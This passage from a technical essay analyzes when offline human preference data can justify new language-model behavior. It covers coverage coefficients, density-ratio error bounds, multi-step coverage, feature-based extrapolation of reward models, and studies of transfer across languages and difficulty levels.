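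$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^2\right] = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu} - 1\right)^2\right] = 1 + 2\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

$D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-squared divergence, defined with a factor of one half in front of the variance. Many textbooks omit the half, which removes the 2 from the formula. With either definition, $C(\pi)$ is 1 when the two distributions agree and larger otherwise.

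In the running example, where tuning raises the rare response to 77 percent, $C_{\max}$ is about 766,000 and $C(\pi)$ is about 586,000. The ratio between them is much larger if the policy gives the rare response only once in a thousand answers, which makes $C_{\max}$ 1,000 and $C(\pi)$ only 2.

For single responses from its own model, a developer can estimate $C(\pi)$ by sampling from the tuned policy and averaging the ratios. The average of the squared ratios over the labeled responses has the same expected value, but using it is a mistake because most datasets in the example lack the rare response. On those datasets it gives about 0.05, although $C(\pi)$ is never below 1.

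### From error on the data to error under the policy

Let $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the reward model's error, and suppose the prompts come from the same distribution before and after tuning. The average error under the new policy is a reweighted average over the data, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates the weights from the errors:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\Big| = \Big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,e\Big]\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\Big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}$$

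Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on responses like the labeled ones. At $C(\pi) = 4$, its estimate of the policy's average reward is off by at most 0.2. At $C(\pi) = 100$, the limit is 1, which is useless because any guess between 0 and 1 meets it. In the running example, the multiplier $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ is 766, so guaranteeing an error below 0.5 would require a root-mean-square error of about 0.00065 on responses like the labeled ones.

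The largest ratio, $C_{\max}$, supports a stronger conclusion. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, uses it to show that the mean squared error under the new policy is at most $C_{\max}$ times the mean squared error on the data. This rules out large positive and negative errors that cancel, which the bound above permits.

With preference data, $e$ may contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which makes its mean square meaningless, so one has to measure errors in reward gaps instead. Let $M$ be the mean squared error of $\hat r$'s gap between two independent draws from $\mu$. Half of $M$ is the variance of $e$ around its average for the prompt. The same argument, applied to $\pi/\mu - 1$, shows that the error in the estimated difference $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$ is at most

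$$\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)\; M}.$$

This is zero if the policy hasn't moved. With $C(\pi) = 100$ and a typical gap error of 0.1, it is 0.70. If the base model wrote the labeled responses, the difference is the improvement over the base model. If other models wrote them, as with Olmo 3, the data must also cover the base model, and one has to add a second term of the same form for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

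More labels reduce $M$, usually in proportion to $1/n$, so a coefficient ten times as large requires about ten times as many comparisons. Some of this increase is unavoidable. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) points to a problem with two options, one worth 0 and the other worth either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. Telling $+\varepsilon$ from $-\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations of the uncertain option. If that option makes up a fraction $1/C$ of the data, every algorithm needs roughly $C/\varepsilon^2$ observations in total.

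Votes are also less informative when they are nearly unanimous. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labelers would choose the better response 99.3 percent of the time at a reward gap of 5 and 99.8 percent at a gap of 6, so telling these gaps apart takes many votes. The error bound in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) is multiplied by the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope over the possible gaps. That factor is 4 for gaps near zero, about 150 if gaps can reach 5, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. Jia and colleagues consider this exponential growth a basic property of the model, since it recurs throughout the theory.

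### When the bound is too weak to help

Suppose a tuned policy always gives a response that had probability 0.01 under $\mu$, so that $C(\pi) = 100$. If the reward model overrates this response by 1 and is exactly right about everything else, its root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the data and 1 on the policy's response, and the bound holds with equality. If the reward model is instead off by 0.1 everywhere, its error on the policy's response is only 0.1. Average error on held-out comparisons is the same in both cases.

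So a bound of 1 means that average accuracy on the old data doesn't establish whether the policy is good or bad. If a model learns to solve a problem that the base model solved once in a million attempts, its coefficient on that problem is enormous even though its answers are correct. Checking the answers would show that they are correct, but that is new evidence and doesn't reduce the coefficient on the old data.

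The Cauchy-Schwarz step also allows for every pattern of errors, including an error confined to one string. Real reward models generalize, so they can't produce every such pattern. Jiang and Xie describe tighter coefficients that account only for the errors a given class of functions can make, and these can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite. These coefficients are only as trustworthy as the assumption that the true reward belongs to the class, which the next section discusses.

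### Covering one policy or all of them

Reinforcement learning researchers call the largest ratio the concentrability coefficient. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, credit a 2003 paper by Munos with introducing it. Early analyses required the data to cover every policy the algorithm might output. Song and colleagues call the strongest version of this requirement global coverage and trace it to Munos and Szepesvári (2008).

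Why every policy, when a developer will release only one? Write $\hat J$ for a policy's value according to the reward model, $\hat\pi$ for the policy with the highest $\hat J$, and $\pi^*$ for the policy one hopes to match. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first term is the error in the estimated value of $\pi^*$, which is small if the data cover $\pi^*$. The middle term is never positive, since $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimated value. The last term is the error in the estimated value of $\hat\pi$, and nobody knows in advance which policy $\hat\pi$ will be. The search also favors policies whose value the reward model overestimates.

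For example, suppose a prompt has one common response and 1,000 rare ones, each with a true reward 0.5 lower, and 16 people compare each rare response with the common one. There is a 94 percent chance that at least one rare response wins 12 or more of its 16 votes. Its estimated reward is then at least 1.1 above the common response's, and a policy that maximizes estimated reward will give a rare response every time. The common response appears in all 16,000 comparisons, but estimating its reward precisely doesn't prevent overestimating the reward of a rare one.

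Covering every policy solves this problem but is infeasible for unrestricted text. If there are $N$ possible responses, at least one has a probability of $1/N$ or less under $\mu$, and the policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of at least $N$. For responses of 500 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, $N$ is $10^{2500}$. Jiang and Xie cite a similar example from Chen and Jiang (2019), in which each path through a tree is a separate policy and no dataset can cover them all well.

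The alternative is single-policy coverage, where only $\pi^*$ has to be close to the data. Relying on this condition takes a different algorithm, typically a pessimistic one, which lowers its estimates for poorly covered responses so that they aren't chosen because of a chance overestimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues, who showed that a sample size proportional to the optimal policy's coverage coefficient is enough to come close to that policy. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that collected the data.

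That last part concerns the worst case. Data that miss the optimal policy may still cover a policy that beats the base model, and Jiang and Xie note that the guarantee then holds against that policy. But the guarantee is fairly weak for new behavior, because it compares the output only with the best policy that the labels cover well. If the labels cover nothing better than the base model's usual responses, an algorithm can meet the guarantee by staying about as good as the base model, without learning whether the rare response was better.

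The kind of coverage a method needs can depend on how it trains. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to reach the best policy. For RLHF, their proof requires coverage only of policies within a fixed KL divergence of the base model, because RLHF can measure that divergence on the policy's own samples, which DPO doesn't use.

### Long responses

A response's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so the 5 percent increase per token considered earlier gives a 500-token response a ratio of $1.05^{500}$, or about $4 \times 10^{10}$. The ratio stays below 10 only if the average increase per token is under half a percent.

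The average coefficient also grows exponentially, but more slowly. Suppose a response consists of 500 independent choices between two options, such as "but" or "however", that are equally likely under $\mu$. The tuned policy favors one option in each choice. If it picks that option 55 percent of the time, each choice multiplies $C(\pi)$ by $2(0.55^2 + 0.45^2) = 1.01$. The last column below assumes a root-mean-square reward error of 0.1 on the data.

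| Probability of the favored option | $C(\pi)$ | $C_{\max}(\pi)$ | Limit on average reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.2 | 20,000 | 0.11 |
| 55% | 145 | $5 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.2 |
| 60% | $3.3 \times 10^{8}$ | $4 \times 10^{39}$ | 1,800 |

In the first row, the average coefficient provides a useful guarantee, but the largest ratio would not. In the second row, neither provides one, even though a reader might notice only that the model uses "however" slightly more often. If the reward depends on the content and not on these wording choices, the true error may not have changed.

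### When people judge only the whole sequence

In the general reinforcement learning problem, an agent observes a state, takes an action, moves to another state and continues for $H$ steps. The full sequence is a trajectory. This setting allows a weaker kind of coverage, called state-action or per-step coverage, which requires only that the data contain each state-action pair often enough, in any sequence.

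Per-step and whole-trajectory coefficients can differ enormously. For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons 20 times. The data come from random presses, and the new policy always presses A. At each step the density ratio is 2, because half the recorded presses were A. For whole trajectories it is $2^{20}$, about a million. If every press had its own recorded reward, a small dataset would be enough, but importance weighting over whole trajectories would still need about a million of them. Jiang and Xie call this problem the curse of horizon. Zhan and colleagues show that for any per-step coefficient $C$, there are problems with $H$ steps where the trajectory coefficient is $C^H$.

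Human preferences usually concern whole trajectories, and Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage isn't always enough to learn from such preferences. For any per-step coefficient above 1 and at least two steps, there are problems where a shortfall remains however many comparisons are collected, even when a trajectory's reward is just the sum of its per-step rewards.

For example, suppose an agent acts twice, choosing A or B each time, and the data contain only the sequences AB and BA. Each action appears half the time at each step, so the per-step ratio for the policy AA is 2. Let $u$ be the advantage of A over B at the first step and $v$ its advantage at the second. Votes between AB and BA measure only $u - v$, so no number of them can determine whether AA beats BB, which depends on $u + v$.

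Jia and colleagues, however, prove that per-step coverage suffices for comparisons of whole trajectories, apart from factors that grow polynomially with $H$. The two theorems are consistent because their assumptions about the data differ. Jia and colleagues assume that both trajectories come from a single Markov policy, whose choice of action depends only on the current state. With one state per step, such a policy can't produce AB and BA without also producing AA and BB, so $u$ and $v$ can be estimated separately. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories, including those where the second action depends on the first.

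Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that if each trajectory has only one numerical score, whose average is the sum of its step rewards, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C$ is that policy's per-step coefficient. They prove that the $H^4$ factor is unavoidable. With a reward for every step, the known lower bound grows as $H^3$, which is one factor of $H$ smaller. Their method achieves the same leading rate with pairwise preferences, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

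This depends on adding up the step rewards. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, such as a proof. They construct a family of these tasks where the per-step coefficient is at most 2, yet any algorithm may still need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for $H$ steps. By their formula, guaranteeing a success rate within 1/8 of the best takes at least 260,000 trajectories for 20 steps and 270 million for 30. So many are needed because almost every recorded attempt fails, and a failure doesn't indicate which step was wrong.

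For text, the weaker coverage condition doesn't help, even where the theorem applies. The state before each token is the prompt plus the response so far. Different beginnings never lead to the same state, so by the last token the state-action pair includes the entire response, and the per-step ratio equals the trajectory ratio. Jia and colleagues themselves make this point about DPO. Their improvement matters for problems such as robotics, where many histories can lead to the same state.

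### Hard problems with several steps

Estimation becomes harder still when an agent's actions have unknown consequences, even under assumptions that would make ordinary prediction easy. Wang and colleagues make two such assumptions. The first is realizability, meaning that the class of functions being fitted contains the right answer. In their case, the expected future reward of every action, under every policy, is exactly a linear function of $d$ known features. The second is that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. They still construct problems where estimating one policy's value to within a constant takes on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, where $H$ is the number of steps. For ten features and ten steps, that expression is almost 10 million. The size of the problems isn't the cause, since they have only two actions and a number of states proportional to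 $dH$.

This happens because errors grow from one step to the next. The usual way to value an action is to add its immediate reward to the estimated value of the state it leads to. An error in that estimate enters the regression for the previous step, which can magnify it, and this repeats back to the first step. Wang and colleagues give one hard example with random rewards and another with random transitions, so either can cause this growth.

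Their coverage assumption is about features and doesn't bound density ratios. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that bounding the ratios would not make the method work if realizability was the only other assumption. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2022) proved them right in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their lower bound grows polynomially with the number of states, even though the density ratios are bounded and the function class contains the correct values. A language agent's states are histories of text, and their number grows exponentially with length, so the lower bound does too.

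Algorithms with good guarantees therefore make extra assumptions, and a common one is Bellman completeness. It requires that when any function in the class is used to estimate future value, the values computed from it for one step earlier also form a function in the class. Jiang and Xie point out that enlarging the class can break this condition, because each added function has to satisfy it too. A developer can choose a larger network to represent more functions, as in ordinary prediction, but can't assume that doing so brings the condition closer to being true.

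Single-turn text avoids most of this. Writing a token has a known effect, which is to make the text one token longer. Song and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, so $H = 1$. Fitting a reward model is then ordinary prediction from labeled examples, with no later estimates feeding into earlier ones, and Wang and colleagues note that their two assumptions suffice in the one-step case. The developer can also sample the tuned policy's responses freely and score them all. The remaining difficulty is that the scores may be wrong. This is the coverage problem from the beginning of this section, with a single action that may be thousands of tokens long.

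That exemption doesn't apply to an agent that runs commands, visits websites or talks with a user over several turns, because its next state depends on something the developer doesn't control. Suppose a log contains 10,000 sessions, and a new policy starts with an action that appears in one session in 1,000. About ten sessions show what follows. If the policy then takes a second action that is equally rare in that situation, the expected number of sessions containing both is 0.01. Even if the reward model could score a description of the outcome perfectly, the developer wouldn't know how often the outcome occurs.

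Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for unknown environments has a second error term, which grows with the number of steps and with a separate coefficient for how well the data cover the transitions that the target policy would encounter. If the agent works in a sandbox that the developer can reset and rerun, new trials can supply the missing transition data, and only the human labels remain offline. This is much harder when the environment includes people, such as the patients and users Jiang and Xie give as examples, because nobody has an accurate simulator of how they will respond.

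## Extrapolating through shared features

The best reason to think that offline feedback can justify new behavior is that reward may depend on a response only through features such as correctness and tone. If it does, and the labeled pairs vary those features enough, old comparisons can determine a preference about a response no labeler has seen. Density ratios don't capture this because they are computed on each response as a separate string, so a long new response is always far from the data by this measure.

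### Features in place of strings

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar turn this idea into two assumptions. The first, latent sufficiency, is that the reward depends on the prompt $x$ and response $y$ only through a list of features, $z = g(x,y)$, for some function $g$. One part of the list, $z^X$, describes the prompt alone, for example its topic. The other, $z^T$, describes the response in light of the prompt, for example whether it is factually correct.

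The second assumption, latent positivity, is the earlier positivity condition applied to features. Every combination of prompt features and features of the two responses must have some chance of coming up:

$$0 < P(Z^X = z^X,\; Z^T = z^T,\; Z'^T = z'^T) < 1$$

Under these two assumptions, plus consistency and unconfoundedness as before, the share of people who would choose $y$ over $y'$ equals the share who chose the corresponding response in labeled pairs with the same features:

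$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid Z^X=z^X,\, Z^T=z^T,\, Z'^T=z'^T]$$

Sufficiency lets the analyst swap the new pair for any other pair with the same features, because people would vote the same way on both. Latent positivity ensures that a large enough dataset will contain such pairs. The rest of the argument is the same as for exact responses.

Matching every combination still takes a lot of data. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million kinds of response and a trillion kinds of pair. Some combinations are also rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that complete answers tend to be long, so a dataset may contain few that are both complete and succinct.

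### When the reward is a weighted sum

A further assumption reduces the requirement enormously. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $r^*(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, with unknown weights $\theta$. Zhu and colleagues analyze this case and note that for a language model, $\phi$ usually comes from removing the network's last layer. The reward gap between two responses then depends only on their feature contrast:

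$$r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y') = \theta^\top\big(\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')\big)$$

Each labeled comparison $i$ has a contrast $d_i$, and $v$ is the contrast between the new response and a familiar one. If $v$ is a combination of labeled contrasts, $v = \sum_i c_i d_i$, then the new reward gap is the same combination of labeled gaps, $\theta^\top v = \sum_i c_i\, \theta^\top d_i$, and enough votes will determine it. If $v$ lies outside their span, some direction $u$ is orthogonal to every $d_i$ but not to $v$. Adding any nonzero multiple of $u$ to $\theta$ then changes the new gap without changing any predicted vote.

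With 20 features, 20 independent contrasts are enough, whereas the unrestricted version needed a trillion kinds of pair. Most of the extrapolation therefore comes from assuming that the effects add up, which they often don't. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the same change can help one and hurt the other. A linear model can represent this if $\phi$ includes a separate conciseness feature for each task, but then the labels have to cover each of those features.

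Being in the span is a yes-or-no matter, like positivity. The graded version uses the matrix of labeled contrasts:

$$\Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d_i d_i^\top, \qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_D^{-1} v}$$

This covariance-weighted norm is small if the labeled pairs often differ in the direction $v$ and large if they seldom do. If $\Sigma_D$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse gives the norm for contrasts in the span, and the norm of any other contrast counts as infinite. When each response has a private feature, $\Sigma_D$ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph from earlier, and extrapolation is possible only along chains of comparisons.

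The norm has a simple interpretation in votes. Near an even split, the estimated gap has a standard error of about $2\|v\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}/\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ comparisons are worth about $n/\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}$ direct votes on the new pair. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the weights that holds with probability $1-\delta$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it implies that for some constant $C$,

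$$\big|(\hat\theta - \theta)^\top v\big| \;\le\; C\,\|v\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}\sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

when $\Sigma_D$ is invertible. The factor $\gamma$ shrinks as the possible reward gaps grow. The number of possible responses, which was $10^{2500}$ in the earlier example, doesn't appear, and neither does any density ratio. A response can have probability zero under $\mu$ and still have a small norm.

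Zhu and colleagues also explain why the contrasts matter rather than the features themselves. Suppose labelers compare two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first feature is the same in both, so its weight remains unknown, but it cancels in the comparison. The contrast $(0,1)$ has a norm of 1, while the raw vector $(1,1)$ has an infinite norm.

### A best response that nobody labeled

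Song and colleagues give a small example with one prompt and three responses:

$$\phi(y_1) = (1,0), \qquad \phi(y_2) = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12), \qquad \phi(y_3) = (0,1)$$

The base model gives each of the three responses a third of the time, and labelers compare only the first two. The printed weights are $(10, 1)$, which give rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1 and make the unlabeled response the worst. The accompanying argument works only if that response is the best, so this section uses the reversed weights $(1, 10)$, which give rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

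Under the Bradley-Terry model, labelers choose $y_2$ over $y_1$ 98.9 percent of the time, and we can recover the gap of 4.5 from enough votes. The labeled contrast is $\phi(y_2) - \phi(y_1) = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The contrast between $y_3$ and $y_2$ is the same vector, so $y_3$ must be better than $y_2$ by another 4.5. The votes determine only the difference between the two weights, which is 9, but that is enough to calculate this gap.

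With $\beta = 1$, the ideal tuned policy gives $y_3$ 98.9 percent of the time and $y_2$ 1.1 percent. Both labeled responses become rarer. Several groups had noticed in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, which looked like a malfunction. Song and colleagues argue that this drop is desirable when the best response is missing from the data and the features point to it.

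Their coverage condition uses the features themselves rather than their differences, which can make it too weak for comparisons. If the third response had features $(0,2)$ instead, the labeled features $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ would still span the plane, so the condition would still hold. But the contrast between $y_3$ and $y_2$ would be $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$, which is not a multiple of the labeled contrast between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Weights of $(1,10)$ would then make $y_3$ the best response and weights of $(-19,-10)$ would make it the worst, yet both predict the same votes between $y_1$ and $y_2$.

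Now return to the original features and add a third one, a hazard, which only the unlabeled response has:

$$\phi(y_1) = (1,0,0), \qquad \phi(y_2) = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0), \qquad \phi(y_3) = (0,1,1)$$

Let the weights be $(1, 10, h)$, so the reward of $y_3$ is $10 + h$. If $h = 0$, $y_3$ is still the best response, but if $h = -20$, its reward is $-10$ and it is by far the worst. The votes are equally likely under both values of $h$, as in the earlier proof about responses that can't appear in the data, so more comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ can't distinguish them.

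The trained reward model will still have a weight for the hazard. The gradient of the loss is a combination of labeled contrasts, which all have zero in the third position, so training never changes that weight. If it starts at zero, it stays there, and the reward model scores the hazardous response 4.5 above the best labeled one. The model will still have excellent accuracy on new comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$.

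Labels on hazardous responses other than $y_3$ would fix this. Suppose 1 percent of comparisons were between responses that differed only in the hazard. The squared norm of the contrast between $y_3$ and $y_2$ would then be about 101, so 10,000 comparisons would be about as informative as 100 direct votes. If the hazard is equally bad wherever it appears, this is much more efficient than waiting for a one-in-a-million string.

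Song and colleagues also tested extrapolation in simulations, the first of which used 100 responses with 16 features each. They drew random feature vectors for 99 of the responses, with absolute values summing to one, and gave the last response a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The true weight on the first feature was 5 and the other weights were random numbers between $-2$ and 2, so the last response was the best possible. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, whose features span all 16 dimensions. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the average log probability of the preferred responses fell.

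The second simulation used 500 responses that shared no features. Their rewards were independent random values between $-10$ and 10, and the 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 250 responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other 250, although the data contained no information about which of them were good. So a shift of probability toward unlabeled responses can be correct extrapolation or a mistake, and a developer can't tell which from a fall in the probabilities of labeled responses.

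These simulations gave the learner the right features. With real text, it has to find them.

### Transfer to other languages

There is good evidence that reward models can find useful shared features. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them to improve models that answer in another, for summaries in six languages and chat in three. Almost no Spanish summary appears word for word in English data. Yet when Spanish speakers and others compared the improved models with the same models before preference tuning, they preferred the improved versions, in the best case more than 70 percent of the time.

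A reward model trained on another language sometimes worked better than one trained on the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model also learns accidental preferences for particular words, and that a policy writing in a different language can't exploit these preferences because it rarely uses those words. Their evidence for this is a weak result from a regression on word counts, which explained slightly more of the reward models' scores within a language than across languages (an $R^2$ of 0.65 against 0.63). If they are right, moving away from the labeled data removed some errors and kept the useful features, which no bound based on density ratios would predict.

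The reward models were not very accurate on individual responses. Some of the reward models for chat did worse than a rule based only on length. They still improved the policies on average, which requires only a modest tendency to favor better responses. Wu and colleagues also couldn't predict which pairs of languages would work best from the reward model's accuracy, the similarity of the languages, or the amount of text in pretraining. The evidence that transfer had worked came from evaluating new responses in the target language.

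All of the languages had fairly plentiful data. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on better-resourced languages were often unreliable for Indian languages with little available text. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems without human preferences, similarly found less transfer to languages such as Swahili and Telugu. But *CroCo* (2026) reports that a recent reward model and a recent AI judge beat earlier baselines on a benchmark translated into 23 languages other than English.

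This pattern fits the feature account fairly well. Pretraining on many languages gives a network similar internal features for an English sentence and its Spanish translation, so votes on English responses are also evidence about Spanish ones. The features shared with Swahili are presumably weaker because pretraining included little of it. Wu and colleagues assume that what makes a response good doesn't depend on its language, and they expect less transfer where culture matters. For example, a perfect translation of a joke may have every feature the reward model uses and still not be funny.

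### From easy problems to hard ones

Transfer from easy tasks to hard ones matters more for new capabilities, because people may be unable to judge the hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu et al., 2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used the models to score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. The models judged whether each step of a solution was correct. Step correctness is plausibly a feature that easy and hard problems share, since an algebra mistake is much the same in both.

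In their best result with a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a 500-problem test from 28.8 to 34.0 percent. The model solved 26 more problems, of which 23 were easy (accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 percent) and three were hard (14.9 to 16.0 percent). With a different training set and a weaker starting model, accuracy on the hard problems rose more, from 12.2 to 14.9 percent.

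Choosing among many attempts gave clearer evidence. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory programming problems, had a 34-billion-parameter policy write 16 programs for each harder problem, and submitted the program the reward model scored highest. On interview-level problems, this raised the share of fully correct programs from 3.3 percent for a single attempt to 10.7 percent. On competition problems, the share rose from 0 to 3 percent, or three problems out of 100. A reward model can only choose a correct program if the policy writes one, so these results depend partly on the policy. Both models are small and old by current standards.

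Other studies differ on how far such generalization goes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy questions gave 70 to 100 percent of the benefit of training on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that generalization was limited. It fell significantly as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

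The two results may be less contradictory than they look. The earlier study also found signs of a decline at large gaps, and that different measures of difficulty classify different questions as hard. It cautions that, throughout this line of work, researchers can measure generalization only on questions that someone can answer reliably, and the models may have seen some of the hard test questions during pretraining.

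People could check the results of extrapolating across languages and levels of difficulty. Those results support the claim that reward models often generalize to new kinds of responses, and that tuning on them often improves responses on average. Whether people would prefer any particular new response is much less certain, because these reward models were often wrong about individual responses.

### Whether the model learned the right features

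Two experiments by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show what can go wrong even if a short list of features determines the reward. The first uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI feedback in which each response has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and computed the preference labels from it, so latent sufficiency held by construction. The reward model received only the text, represented by fixed internal features of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and had to learn what determined the reward.

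They built training sets of 15,000 pairs that varied in how strongly the two scores were correlated. They tested each model twice, once on new pairs like its training data and once only on pairs where the more truthful response followed instructions less well. The last column below gives the squared norm of the contrast in which one score rises by a unit and the other falls by a unit, assuming that both score differences have a variance of one.

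| Training correlation | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the scores disagree | Squared norm of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 20 |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so ordinary data resemble the third row, where accuracy falls from 67.8 percent on similar pairs to 59.7 percent on pairs whose scores disagree. The correlation explains only part of this drop, since accuracy was already 4.8 points lower on disagreeing pairs when the training correlation was zero. Those pairs tend to have smaller reward gaps, which makes them harder to order. The third column shows the effect of the correlation more clearly, with accuracy on disagreeing pairs falling from 64.5 to 57.8 percent as the training correlation rises. Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes, so a developer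 who tested only on those would miss most of the problem.

Positivity technically holds in all four rows, because every training set contains some disagreements. The linear theory also predicts only a small loss for a model that knows the two scores. At a correlation of 0.9, the 15,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 750 direct votes on a disagreement, which is plenty for estimating two weights. Most of the difficulty was probably in learning from text that truthfulness and instruction following are separate. Even on similar pairs, no model reached 70 percent accuracy, though anyone who knew the scores and the formula would get every pair right except ties. A larger reward model with all its layers trained might do better, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar didn't test one.

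In the second experiment, the one with helpfulness and harmlessness labels described earlier, all three designs stayed below 55 percent on combinations missing from the training data. The most elaborate design, which discouraged the network from encoding the prompt type, did worst, at 53.5 percent. When 10 percent of the training examples were mismatched, it did best of the three, at 58.9 percent, and with an even mix it reached 63.7 percent. The design helped when the training data had a little overlap, but it couldn't make up for having none.

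Some theorems give conditions under which a model can recover the right features. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves this for rewards that are linear in the hidden features. For $n$ features, the data must include $n$ linearly independent feature vectors and $n$ linearly independent ways of weighting them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) considers data from several environments and requires, among other things, that only the irrelevant features change between environments while the relation between relevant features and reward stays the same.

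Both theorems need the data to vary in the right ways and assume that the hidden features generate everything relevant. A feature that is zero in every labeled response fails the first theorem's variation condition. The second theorem assumes that the network's representation is an invertible mixture of the relevant and irrelevant features, so no relevant information is lost. Neither assumption is easy to check for a real network.

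A different design may also help a reward model find better features. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trained a reward model to generate reasoning about a response before scoring it. On two benchmarks unlike its training data, the model chose the better response 82.8 and 72.1 percent of the time. This was the best overall result among the methods compared, though the model still erred on more than a quarter of the pairs in the second benchmark. Reasoning could plausibly reduce reliance on superficial cues such as length, because a model that works through a proof can use more than the proof's appearance to judge it.

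### Whether the data can reveal a missing feature

Latent sufficiency is easier to believe when the list of features is longer, but a longer list requires more coverage. If every response is its own feature, sufficiency is trivially true and extrapolation is impossible. A single feature such as length is easy to cover, but nobody would believe that it determines the reward. Any argument from shared features needs a list between these extremes, and the labels can test only part of that choice.

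Labeled pairs can expose a feature the reward model omits if the two responses in a pair differ in that feature. Suppose the reward model rates both responses equally in each of 400 pairs, and only one response in each pair has citations. If the responses with citations win 65 percent of the time, the difference from an even split is six standard errors, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. But someone has to think of checking for citations, or search for such patterns automatically. The result also doesn't show that people value citations themselves, since responses with citations may also be more accurate.

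If two features always differ together, the comparisons can't separate their effects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that leaving out a relevant feature then biases the estimated effects of the others (omitted-variable bias). This does no harm on new pairs where the features still go together, but it matters when tuning separates them, for instance by producing wrong answers with citations.

Votes can't show whether labelers prefer a feature that never differs within a pair, even if it is common in the data. Suppose labelers read hundreds of refusals and hundreds of full answers to dangerous questions, but every pair contained either two refusals or two full answers. Their votes would not show whether they preferred refusals or full answers. Counting how often a behavior appears in a dataset can therefore give false confidence, because the evidence depends on how often the behavior was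 compared with an alternative.

The covariance-weighted norm depends only on the features of the responses, so it can reveal such gaps before anyone votes. But it can only reveal gaps in features that $\phi$ includes. In the hazard example, the contrast between $y_3$ and $y_2$ has an infinite norm under the three-feature description but a norm of 1 under the two-feature description, the same as for a pair that labelers compared directly. Both descriptions fit the votes and predict held-out comparisons equally well.

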